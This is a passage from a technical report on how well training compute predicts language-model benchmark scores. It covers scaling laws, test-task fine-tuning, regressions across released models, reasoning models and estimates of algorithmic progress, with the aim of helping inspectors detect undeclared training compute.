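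Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, built a set of 104 models to study this. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, learned from one of three data sets, and used between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. Their prediction error L followed

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where C is compute, M is the number of tokens per parameter, E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and a, b and η are constants fitted to the data. Changing M moves the whole curve up or down without changing how quickly error falls as compute grows. A poor choice of M therefore costs the same multiple of compute at every size.

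The formula gives that multiple. Suppose a developer uses k times the ideal number of tokens per parameter. The two terms in brackets are equal at the ideal ratio, so the part of the error that training can remove is (k^η + k^−η) ÷ 2 times as large as it needs to be. To make up for this with extra compute, the developer would need to multiply compute by

[(k^η + k^−η) ÷ 2]^(1/η)

With η at 0.15, a typical value for language models, a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter uses only about 1.2 times as much compute as it would take to reach the same loss at the ideal ratio. At 640 tokens per parameter, it uses about 2.4 times as much (own calculations, taking 20 tokens per parameter as ideal).

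An inspector can correct for this, because a developer who calculates compute from the model's design has to know the number of parameters and training tokens, and can declare both. The correction matters most for a developer who uses the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters when most others don't. If the baseline comes from heavily over-trained models, that developer would appear to have used two or three times the declared compute.

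Other design choices matter too, and finding good ones takes compute. Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 small models with different widths, depths and batch sizes. Several performed poorly, and the researchers kept four designs. The EU doesn't count failed experiments towards a model's declared compute, so a developer who searches more thoroughly can lawfully get a better model for the same declared total.

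When a developer keeps the data and design fixed and changes only the scale, scores on some benchmarks are very predictable. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The two larger models together took more than 100 times as much compute as all 16 small ones. The predicted MMLU scores were 48.4% and 51.3%, and the actual scores were 49.0% and 51.6%. Those errors are equivalent to a difference in compute of about 1.1× or less.

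The same method failed badly on ARC-Challenge. It predicted 51.5% and 52.7%, but the models scored 61.9% and 63.8%. An inspector who used that curve as a baseline would have calculated compute factors between 5× and 6× for two models whose developer had published everything. Using the slope between the two large models instead would give factors above 100×, because 2.4 times as much compute raised the score by only 1.9 points.

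Bhagia and colleagues first predicted a model's prediction error on the benchmark from its size and training tokens, then predicted its score from that error. On ARC-Challenge, mistakes in the two steps added up. So a single benchmark isn't safe to use, even with a developer's own records.

### Training after the main phase

Post-training, the training that follows the long first phase, can change scores a great deal with little compute, and developers keep most of it secret. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* applied three methods to the same starting model and tested the resulting models on 83 problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition.

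The starting model scored 57.3% on AMC. Two methods that needed no correct answers raised the score to 61.5% and 69.2%, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, raised it to 74.9%. If AMC scores rose with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, these gains would match those from using about 1.7, 4.5 and 10 times as much compute. The result covers only one model and one narrow test, but the largest gain exceeds any that luck, data or the parameter–token split produced in the experiments above.

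*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the most useful evidence about this kind of training. "Training on the test task" means preparing a model for the type of question in a benchmark without showing it the actual test questions. A developer might add questions and answers to the main training text, or choose a data mixture because small models trained on it did well on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

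They collected 56 base models, which are models that have had only the first phase of training. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the largest took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the EU threshold (own calculation). The researchers split them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to preparing for tests. They fitted this equation to the scores:

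score = guessing score + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error

Here c is the point on the compute scale at which models start to do better than guessing, α is the slope beyond that point, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with equal compute.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. For a model that the older trend puts at 50% on MMLU and 30% on GSM8K, gaining that many points would take about 3.3× and 11× as much training compute, respectively. With the steeper slope of 1.096 that Mertens and colleagues found for smaller models from major developers, it would take about 2.4× and 5.5× as much. An inspector whose baseline came from the older models would have found many of the newer ones suspicious.

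### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't tell how much test preparation each model had received, because most developers don't publish their training data, so they gave every model much more. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model was trained on the material three times.

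Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens. The extra multiple-choice training material was less than 0.005% of that, and the extra mathematics material was 0.03% (own calculation). Even so, some older models went from scoring at chance to scoring well above it, while newer models gained comparatively little.

The researchers also tested their already fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models with equal compute.

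| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap nearly vanished on the first two benchmarks, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Compute also predicted the scores better. R², the share of the variation in scores that the equation explains, rose from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K.

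Compute predicted the models' scores better after fine-tuning than before, so the fine-tuning removed differences that had little to do with compute and kept those related to it. If this much fine-tuning had hidden real differences between models by simply pushing all the scores together, compute should have predicted the scores less well.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They took older models trained with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP and fine-tuned one copy of each, this time with a single pass through the material, leaving another copy unchanged. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads were slightly larger than those of newer models over older ones, as one would expect if every fine-tuned copy but only some of the newer models had been trained for the test. When the researchers then gave both groups the full fine-tuning, the lead shrank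 to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

In another check, they trained a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones using only compute and score. It was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. When the older models had been fine-tuned as practice for the tests, its accuracy was only 52% and 53%, so by this measure they were almost indistinguishable from the newer models.

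Changing the format of the questions gave the same result without any fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Rewriting MMLU in the cloze format cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but for equal compute they did not seem to know more. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the lead depended on the format while the questions stayed the same.

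Preparation also accounted for differences between groups of developers. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After the same fine-tuning, the difference was about one point on each and not statistically significant. From the raw scores alone, an inspector might have concluded that Chinese developers were hiding compute. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had looked very different, also followed nearly the same curve after fine-tuning.

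Meta's Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute. But the 8B model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which by the formula from Gadre and colleagues should have wasted a factor of about 4× in compute (own calculation). Better data, more test preparation or both must have made up for the waste, so one source of spread can cancel out another.

### What an inspector could gain from fine-tuning

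Much of the spread on these benchmarks comes from differences in how well developers prepared their models for the test. An inspector who can fine-tune all the models, including those used to build the baseline, can remove that part of the spread and use a lower threshold.

The R² figures give a rough idea of how much lower. On MMLU, the share of variation the equation left unexplained fell from 5.7% to 1.1%, which implies that the spread in compute terms shrank by a factor of about 2.3. On GSM8K, it shrank by a factor of about 1.6. If the spread was 0.50 orders of magnitude before fine-tuning, it would be about 0.21 afterwards on MMLU and 0.32 on GSM8K. A threshold two standard deviations above the baseline would then fall from 10× to about 2.7× or 4.3×, respectively (own calculations, assuming that scores rise steadily with compute and that compute accounts for nearly all of the explained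 variation).

Scores still followed compute closely after the fine-tuning, so a developer who hid part of the main training phase should still stand out. A developer who hid only some training on test-like questions would escape notice, because the fine-tuning would remove the advantage, but such training uses so little compute that a compute rule has little need to cover it. These are untested inferences from the fit, since nobody in the experiment had hidden any training.

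The fine-tuning took little compute, about 10,000 hours on H100 chips in total, or roughly 180 hours per model (own calculation). However, for several models, including the Qwen 2 family and Llama 3 8B, the standard settings made scores worse, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When they gave newer models the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' settings unchanged, the gap on MMLU moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. An inspector who chose settings carelessly could therefore suspect an honest developer or miss undeclared training.

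Access is a bigger obstacle. To fine-tune a model, the inspector needs either its weights, which the developers of most leading models keep secret, or a fine-tuning service that the developer can't tamper with. For the cloze format, the inspector needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each answer, but the format suits small models better than large ones. Madaan and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on standard MMLU but only 60.6% in the cloze format, although the two scores were closely correlated (0.92) across 70 models.

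The adjustment worked less well on two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, where newer models kept a significant lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match, since most of its questions had four options and those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant, which supports their explanation. But newer models may also have been somewhat more capable for their compute. Even on GSM8K, the uncertainty in one of their analyses is wide enough to allow a remaining gap of about 6 points in either direction. For a model that scores near 50%, that gap is equivalent to roughly a 2× difference in training compute.

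All 56 were also base models, and the newest dates from June 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason step by step. The researchers repeated the test on 36 chat models, which had already been post-trained. Fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

Those chat models had learned mainly to follow instructions and hold conversations. A current reasoning model may have had a large amount of reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Fine-tuning every model on short multiple-choice answers could damage the reasoning model's skill without giving that skill to weaker models. To compare such models on equal terms, an inspector would probably have to give each the same reinforcement learning, which would cost much more than the fine-tuning.

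## Regressions across released models

Controlled experiments isolate single causes, but an inspector also needs to know how much the scores of released models vary from all causes combined. Researchers estimate this by collecting public models, recording each one's training compute and benchmark scores, and fitting a curve that relates the two. The models' distances from the curve reflect developers' skill, luck, specialised training and mistakes in the data. They would also reflect undeclared training, because researchers have to accept the compute figures that developers report.

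The largest study of this kind is the one by Mertens and colleagues, which covers 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025.

### Where the 809 models come from

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the platform Hugging Face ran until March 2025. It listed more than 4,000 open-weight models, all tested in the same way, but left out closed models and some of the largest open ones. Mertens and colleagues therefore added 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Some of TIGER Lab's scores come from tests with the same settings as Hugging Face's, and others come from the models' developers.

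To calculate compute, the researchers also needed to know how many tokens of text each model was trained on, which the Hugging Face leaderboard does not record. They found this figure for 211 base models in developers' papers and web pages. These base models account for 770 leaderboard entries, because developers and hobbyists often publish several fine-tuned versions of the same model. If a version had no token count of its own, the researchers used that of its base model. Each base model has 3.6 entries on average (own calculation), so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independently trained models.

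Only 122 of the models come from the ten developers that the study treats as major: DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's model group), Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. The other 687 come from smaller companies, non-profit groups and individuals.

### How much compute explains

The regression divides release dates into three periods of nine to twelve months each. Each major developer has its own term, and the other developers fall into three groups based on the average compute of their models. Together with compute, these terms explain slightly more than half of the variation in log-odds on MMLU-Pro (R² = 0.526).

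How much of that is due to compute is harder to determine, because later models tend to be larger and some developers mostly train large models. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the variables one at a time in every possible order and averages how much R² rises when each one is added. By this measure, compute explains 32% of the variation, release period and developer together explain another 21%, and the remaining 47% is unexplained.

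Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation, and the unexplained share falls to 36%. Mertens and colleagues think the unexplained share falls because small developers' models vary for reasons specific to each project.

The split hardly changes when quarters or a monthly trend replace the three periods, or when the S-curve has a different shape. A badly chosen equation is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But every version of the analysis uses the same leaderboard scores and published token counts, so these checks can't reveal problems in that data.

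### Differences between developers

The developer terms convert to compute factors in the same way as residuals. The table compares each major developer with the reference group of small developers. The figures for Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepSeek are published, and the rest were calculated for this report from the published coefficients.

| Developer | Compute factor |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× |
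| 01.AI | 23× |
| xAI | 13× |
| OpenAI | 10× |
| Anthropic | 9× |
| Qwen | 7× |
| Google | 6× |
| Meta | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× |

The gap between the best and worst major developers, Nvidia and DeepSeek, is about 27× (own calculation), not the 61× at the top. The 61× is relative to a reference group that probably includes many people who fine-tuned someone else's base model, so it is partly a comparison between a large company and amateurs.

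Some of these estimates are also very uncertain. OpenAI's 95% range runs from about 0.2× to 550× (own calculation, treating the slope as exact), and Anthropic's and xAI's are about as wide. All three companies keep their compute secret.

A developer's lead may not hold at every size either. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the regression only to the larger half of the major developers' models, Nvidia, which had led the full sample, came last. Every other developer was ahead of it by a factor of more than 20,000 (own calculation, taking Nvidia as the reference developer, as the published coefficients imply). That number is too uncertain to take literally, because it comes from 61 models and a very flat slope, and perhaps from only one or two Nvidia models. But the result still means that an inspector can't assume a developer's efficiency on small models applies to large ones.

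Incomplete compute counts may explain part of the top models' lead. For example, Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, and the estimate of six operations per parameter per token excludes the compute another model used to generate that text.

### Differences between one developer's models

Comparing a developer's models only with each other would not avoid these problems. The major developers' models still differ widely after the regression accounts for compute, release period and developer. A model at the 90th percentile gets 41× as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile.

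A model at the 90th percentile therefore scores as if it had about 6.4 times its actual compute, and one at the 10th percentile as if it had about 16% of it. If the residuals are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude of compute (own calculations). This spread is large but believable, since later training alone raised one model's mathematics score by about as much as 10 times the compute would have.

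A test for undeclared training should leave the developer term out of its baseline, so differences between developers have to be added back to the spread. The ten developer effects have a standard deviation of about 0.44 orders of magnitude. Combining this with the 0.63 gives a total of about 0.77, which raises the compute factor for a model two standard deviations above the baseline from 18× to about 35× (own calculations, giving each developer equal weight and treating the two sources of variation as independent). The total is probably somewhat too high, because errors in the estimated developer effects make developers look more different than they are.

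The spread is much wider in the full sample of 809 models, at roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude even with developer terms included (own calculation from the slope, the range of compute and the explained shares). Many of these models are small and score only slightly better than guessing, and at that level a difference of one or two points converts to a large compute factor. Amateur fine-tuning can also make a model worse. A regulator that based its threshold on this sample would set it far too high for large companies' models.

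The 0.63 may also be too high. Major developers release versions of their models for mathematics or programming, which can score poorly on a general exam despite using as much compute as the main version. Errors in the data also add to the spread. If the compute figures are as accurate as Epoch AI's "Confident" label implies and the scores have an error equivalent to 0.15 orders of magnitude, the true spread among one developer's models is about 0.54 (own calculation).

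On MATH Level 5, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186×, which corresponds to a spread of 0.89 orders of magnitude (own calculation). Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers worked especially hard on mathematics. An inspector who used only a mathematics benchmark would therefore need a much higher threshold than one who used MMLU-Pro.

### Why compute can still explain most of the frontier

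Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of each period. This is compatible with the 32% because the two figures measure different things.

For the frontier, they compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Corrected for guessing, the scores were 30.2% and 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression divides the rise as follows.

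| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Later release period | +0.7 |
| Different developer | +0.3 |
| Residual of the individual model | −1.3 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model. GPT-4.5's compute figure is an outsider's estimate, but even if it is four times too high, extra compute accounts for about 2.4 of the 2.5 rise (own calculation). If models with outsiders' compute estimates are excluded, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of 1.8 (own calculation from the scores).

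Compute dominates these comparisons because it varied much more than efficiency did. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the sample's 95th percentile for compute was 1,321 times its 5th. Both ratios are much larger than the 41× difference in efficiency.

The percentages give compute's share of a single model's improvement over a very weak starting point. That share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, and both figures are consistent with starting from a model trained with only about 10^18 FLOP (own calculation). With a starting point that low, nearly all of the improvement to GPT-4.5 is bound to come from compute. Similarly, age explains most of the difference in height between toddlers and adults but none of the difference between two 40-year-olds. An inspector compares models with the same declared compute, so the frontier result is no reason to expect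 a narrow spread in their capability.

Efficiency has a much larger effect on the compute needed to reach a given performance. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. In the regression, the later release period and the change of developer contribute about equally to the saving.

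### Earlier and parallel studies

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) related benchmark scores to compute with S-shaped curves, using public models from many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that models from different developers may differ in how well they convert compute into ability, and that a single curve does not account for this.

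Ruan and colleagues built that difference into their method. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families, such as Llama 2, and used principal component analysis to summarize them in a few combined scores, called components. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9.

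Across families, compute was a much worse predictor of capability. In one test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on particular tasks. Predictions from the component scores were considerably more accurate than those from training compute. The researchers attribute this to differences in efficiency between families.

They also express a model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. Dividing this by the model's own compute gives a compute factor with Llama 2 as the baseline. The table shows this factor for six base models from their data that were trained with similar compute. We calculated the factors ourselves using only MMLU scores, which we corrected for guessing, and a line through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

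| Model | Compute (10^22 FLOP) | MMLU score | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 6.3 | 27.8% | 0.05× |
| Gemma 2B | 7.2 | 41.8% | 0.9× |
| Llama 13B | 7.8 | 47.6% | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 43.8% | 1× |
| Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 59.8% | 3.6× |
| Yi 6B | 10.8 | 64.1% | 4.8× |

Falcon 7B scored too close to guessing for its compute factor to be informative. The other five models' factors differ by about 5×, although all five models came out within roughly a year. The line through the two Llama 2 models rises by 1.49 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, almost twice the slope that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. With their slope of 0.789, Yi 6B's compute factor would be 24× (own calculation). Preparation for multiple-choice tests probably explains some of the differences in the table, and fine-tuning every model in the same way can largely remove its effect.

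Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tested whether published details of a model's design could explain differences in capability that scale does not. They studied 92 open base models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They first predicted scores from parameter and training-token counts alone, then added details such as the share of code in the training text, the type of attention mechanism and the kinds of text the model produced when given no prompt.

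The extra details reduced the average error on every benchmark, but only by 3% to 28%. On MMLU with five worked examples, the error fell from 3.97 points to 3.54, and on GSM8K from 6.04 to 5.10. The mix of training text mattered more than most of the design choices unrelated to size. An inspector who asked every developer for this information could therefore explain only a little more of the variation. The quality of the text within each category may matter more, but model documentation rarely describes it in a comparable form.

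The four-point error on MMLU, which looks small beside a 41× gap, probably understates the typical error among models that can do the task. Many of the 92 models are so small that they can only guess, which makes their scores easy to predict. Liu and colleagues also had few models with more than 50 billion parameters, so their results apply least to the sizes that interest regulators.

Epoch AI's plots of scores against estimated compute include larger models. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Scores on MATH Level 5 rise by about 17 percentage points, but individual models' scores lie much further from the trend. Mertens and colleagues also found a wider spread in mathematics. Denain doesn't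 quantify the scatter, and the plots leave out many of the strongest models because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

### Why the fits disagree

Published R² values range from below 0.5 to above 0.9, so one can cite credible evidence that compute predicts ability very well or rather badly.

| Study | Models | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Base models within one family | First component of several benchmarks | Above 0.9 |
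| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 56 base models | MMLU; GSM8K | 0.94; 0.90 |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 base models | 13 benchmark settings | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 122 models from major developers | MMLU-Pro | 0.64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | All 809 models | MMLU-Pro | 0.53 |

The values from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come from before they fine-tuned the models, and their equation separates older models from newer ones. The values from Mertens and colleagues include the period and developer terms.

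Much of the disagreement comes from the range of compute. If the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of c and the spread is s, both in orders of magnitude, then a regression on compute alone gives

R² = c² ÷ (c² + s²)

The next table keeps the spread at 0.63 and changes only the range of compute (own calculations, assuming bell-shaped distributions).

| Compute at the 95th percentile relative to the 5th | R² |
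|---|---|
| 10× | 0.19 |
| 100× | 0.48 |
| 1,321× | 0.69 |
| 10,000× | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.89 |

Capability is equally hard to predict from compute in every row. Including some tiny models is enough to produce a high R², while a regulator who looks only at models near 10^25 FLOP will get a low one. A threshold must therefore be based on the spread in capability among models trained with equal compute, not on R² alone.

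The kind of model also matters because base models lack the differences that later training creates. Most of the 809 entries are further-trained versions of base models, and that training varied widely in kind and quality. Studies that pool public models less selectively tend to find weaker relationships between scale and capability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models in which a general ability score had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters. This gives an R² of about 0.36, close to the 32% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute.

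An inspector needs to measure the differences between training methods, but comparisons within a model family remove most of them. These comparisons also use few data points. The families collected by Ruan and colleagues have fewer than four models on average, and a straight line can fit three or four points very well by chance.

Each benchmark adds its own noise. In Liu and colleagues' study, which used nearly the same models for every benchmark, parameters and tokens explained 85% of the variation on GSM8K but only 29% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Averaging several benchmarks removes some of this noise. Suppose a spread of 0.63 combines a part of 0.45 common to all benchmarks and a part of 0.44 specific to each one. An average over eight benchmarks would then have a spread of about 0.48 (own calculation, assuming the specific parts are independent).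 No study has measured how the spread in compute factors divides into these two parts.

The choice of equation can account for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues fitted a power law, which doesn't naturally follow a score that stays at the guessing level and then climbs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used an equation that allows for the flat stretch, which probably helps explain why their R² on MMLU is 0.94 instead of 0.80. Errors in the compute figures lower R² further, and outsiders' estimates for closed models have larger errors than figures calculated from published token counts.

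### Reasoning models and incomplete compute counts

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, and adding them back did not change how much of the variation was attributed to compute, release period and developer. But ten models among more than 800 could hardly have changed the result, and reasoning models are no longer a small exception. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

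Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how far reasoning models lie from the older trend. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the scores and compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9× as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to training compute.

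These figures are rough. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and results from the Claude models suggest that about half of the gain comes from letting the model work longer on each answer. The gain also depends on the benchmark. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain, measured in equivalent compute, was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond.

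If an inspector put reasoning and non-reasoning models into one group, and half were reasoning models with a 10× advantage, the spread would rise from 0.63 to about 0.80 orders of magnitude (own calculation). A separate baseline for reasoning models would remove that increase only if they all gained about the same amount. If their true gains vary anywhere near as much as Epoch AI's range, reasoning models have a wider spread than the models in the 809-model study.

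An inspector would also have to decide how much compute the models may use when answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that recent models usually score higher than earlier ones when they have a large budget, and that extra budget helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. A model's compute factor can therefore change with the budget, and the factors of different models are comparable only if all the models were tested with the same budget.

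No study published in 2026 appears to have estimated the spread in compute factors among reasoning models. The nearest is Zhu's analysis of a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, which included many of them. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main ability score across 96 model configurations with complete results. In the subset with known compute, compute explained little beyond what release date already did. Compute may now be less predictive of ability, but the result might also arise because newer models have more compute and compute estimates for closed models are poor. Zhu set out to test whether economic benchmarks measure a separate ability and did not calculate compute factors. Ho and colleagues also included reasoning models in their capability scale, but used it to estimate the rate of progress.

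Distillation creates a similar gap in the evidence, because a developer can count very little of the compute behind a distilled model. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, slightly better than a model with 235 billion parameters that reportedly needed nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The difference in size explains at most a factor of about 29. If the compute figure covered all of its training, the small model would have learned from about 2,000 times less text than the large one (own calculation). The figure almost certainly covers only the distillation step and leaves out the training of the teacher and of the 8-billion-parameter model that the distillation started from.

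The 809-model study avoids the first of these omissions because it normally assigns a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. It does not count the compute of a teacher model or of a model that wrote synthetic training text. Some of the 41× may therefore be compute that went uncounted for lawful reasons, and the regression can't separate this compute from skill.

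## How fast the baseline moves

The regression behind the spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude compares each model with others from the same period. An inspector who ignored release dates would be misled, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold in a year, an ordinary model trained today with 9 × 10^24 FLOP scores about the same as an ordinary model trained a year ago with 5.4 × 10^25 (own calculation). An inspector using last year's curve would then estimate that today's model used more than five times the EU threshold, even though the developer declared its compute accurately.

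The inspector can therefore interpret a residual only relative to a date, and has to know how quickly the baseline rises. Published estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, range from under 2× to about 60×. They differ partly because of uncertainty and partly because the studies measure different things.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first, long phase of training. The researchers measured ability by how well models predict a few long-established collections of text, which let them compare old models with new ones. They treated each year's improvements as if developers had gained extra parameters and extra text:

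effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed for a given prediction error falls by a factor of e^(a + b) each year. The fitted factor was about 3, which means the requirement halves roughly every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still takes its range of 2× to 6× a year from this study, although the study's data end before the first reasoning models.

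The equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and mentions a criticism that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between developers. They found that matching the typical MMLU-Pro score of models from July 2024 to March 2025 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute between October 2022 and September 2023. On MATH Level 5, it would have taken 11 times as much. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, these gains are about 3.5× a year on MMLU-Pro and 4.4× a year on MATH Level 5 (own calculations). These rates come closest to what an inspector needs because they describe typical models, but the sample leaves out reasoning models.

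Ho and colleagues looked at the most capable models instead. In their equation relating capability to compute, the constant b reflects the quality of a developer's methods. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average slope of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The factor is 4 if the slope comes only from the Llama 2 family, and 20 if it comes only from Llama 3.1.

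Some estimates measure the compute needed to run a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year, and attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled an estimate of this kind with three based on training. But a model that takes little compute to run may have taken a lot to train, so these figures are a poor guide to how far an inspector should move the baseline.

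*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates from the 2024 study and *The Price of Progress* with a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is about predicting text and another is about the cost of running models.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, whose catalogue of verification methods includes a test for unexplained capability gains. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, posted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, Scher tracked which model reached each of a series of scores with the least training compute.

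| Source | What became cheaper | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a given prediction error | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training a typical model with a given MMLU-Pro score | 3.5× | Not calculated |
| Ho and colleagues | Training the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training (best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
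| MIRI | Training the cheapest model with a given score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model with a given score | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. The first range comes from a later reanalysis with more data, and the MIRI range surrounds Scher's overall guess of 20×.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites rates of improvement from 3× to 60× and argues that a treaty's compute threshold would have to come down as methods improve. An inspector has to raise the baseline for the same reason, and is just as uncertain about how fast to raise it.

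### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed constant. Catch-up progress is how much less compute is needed to match a level that someone has already reached. Catching up can be faster, because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the compute.

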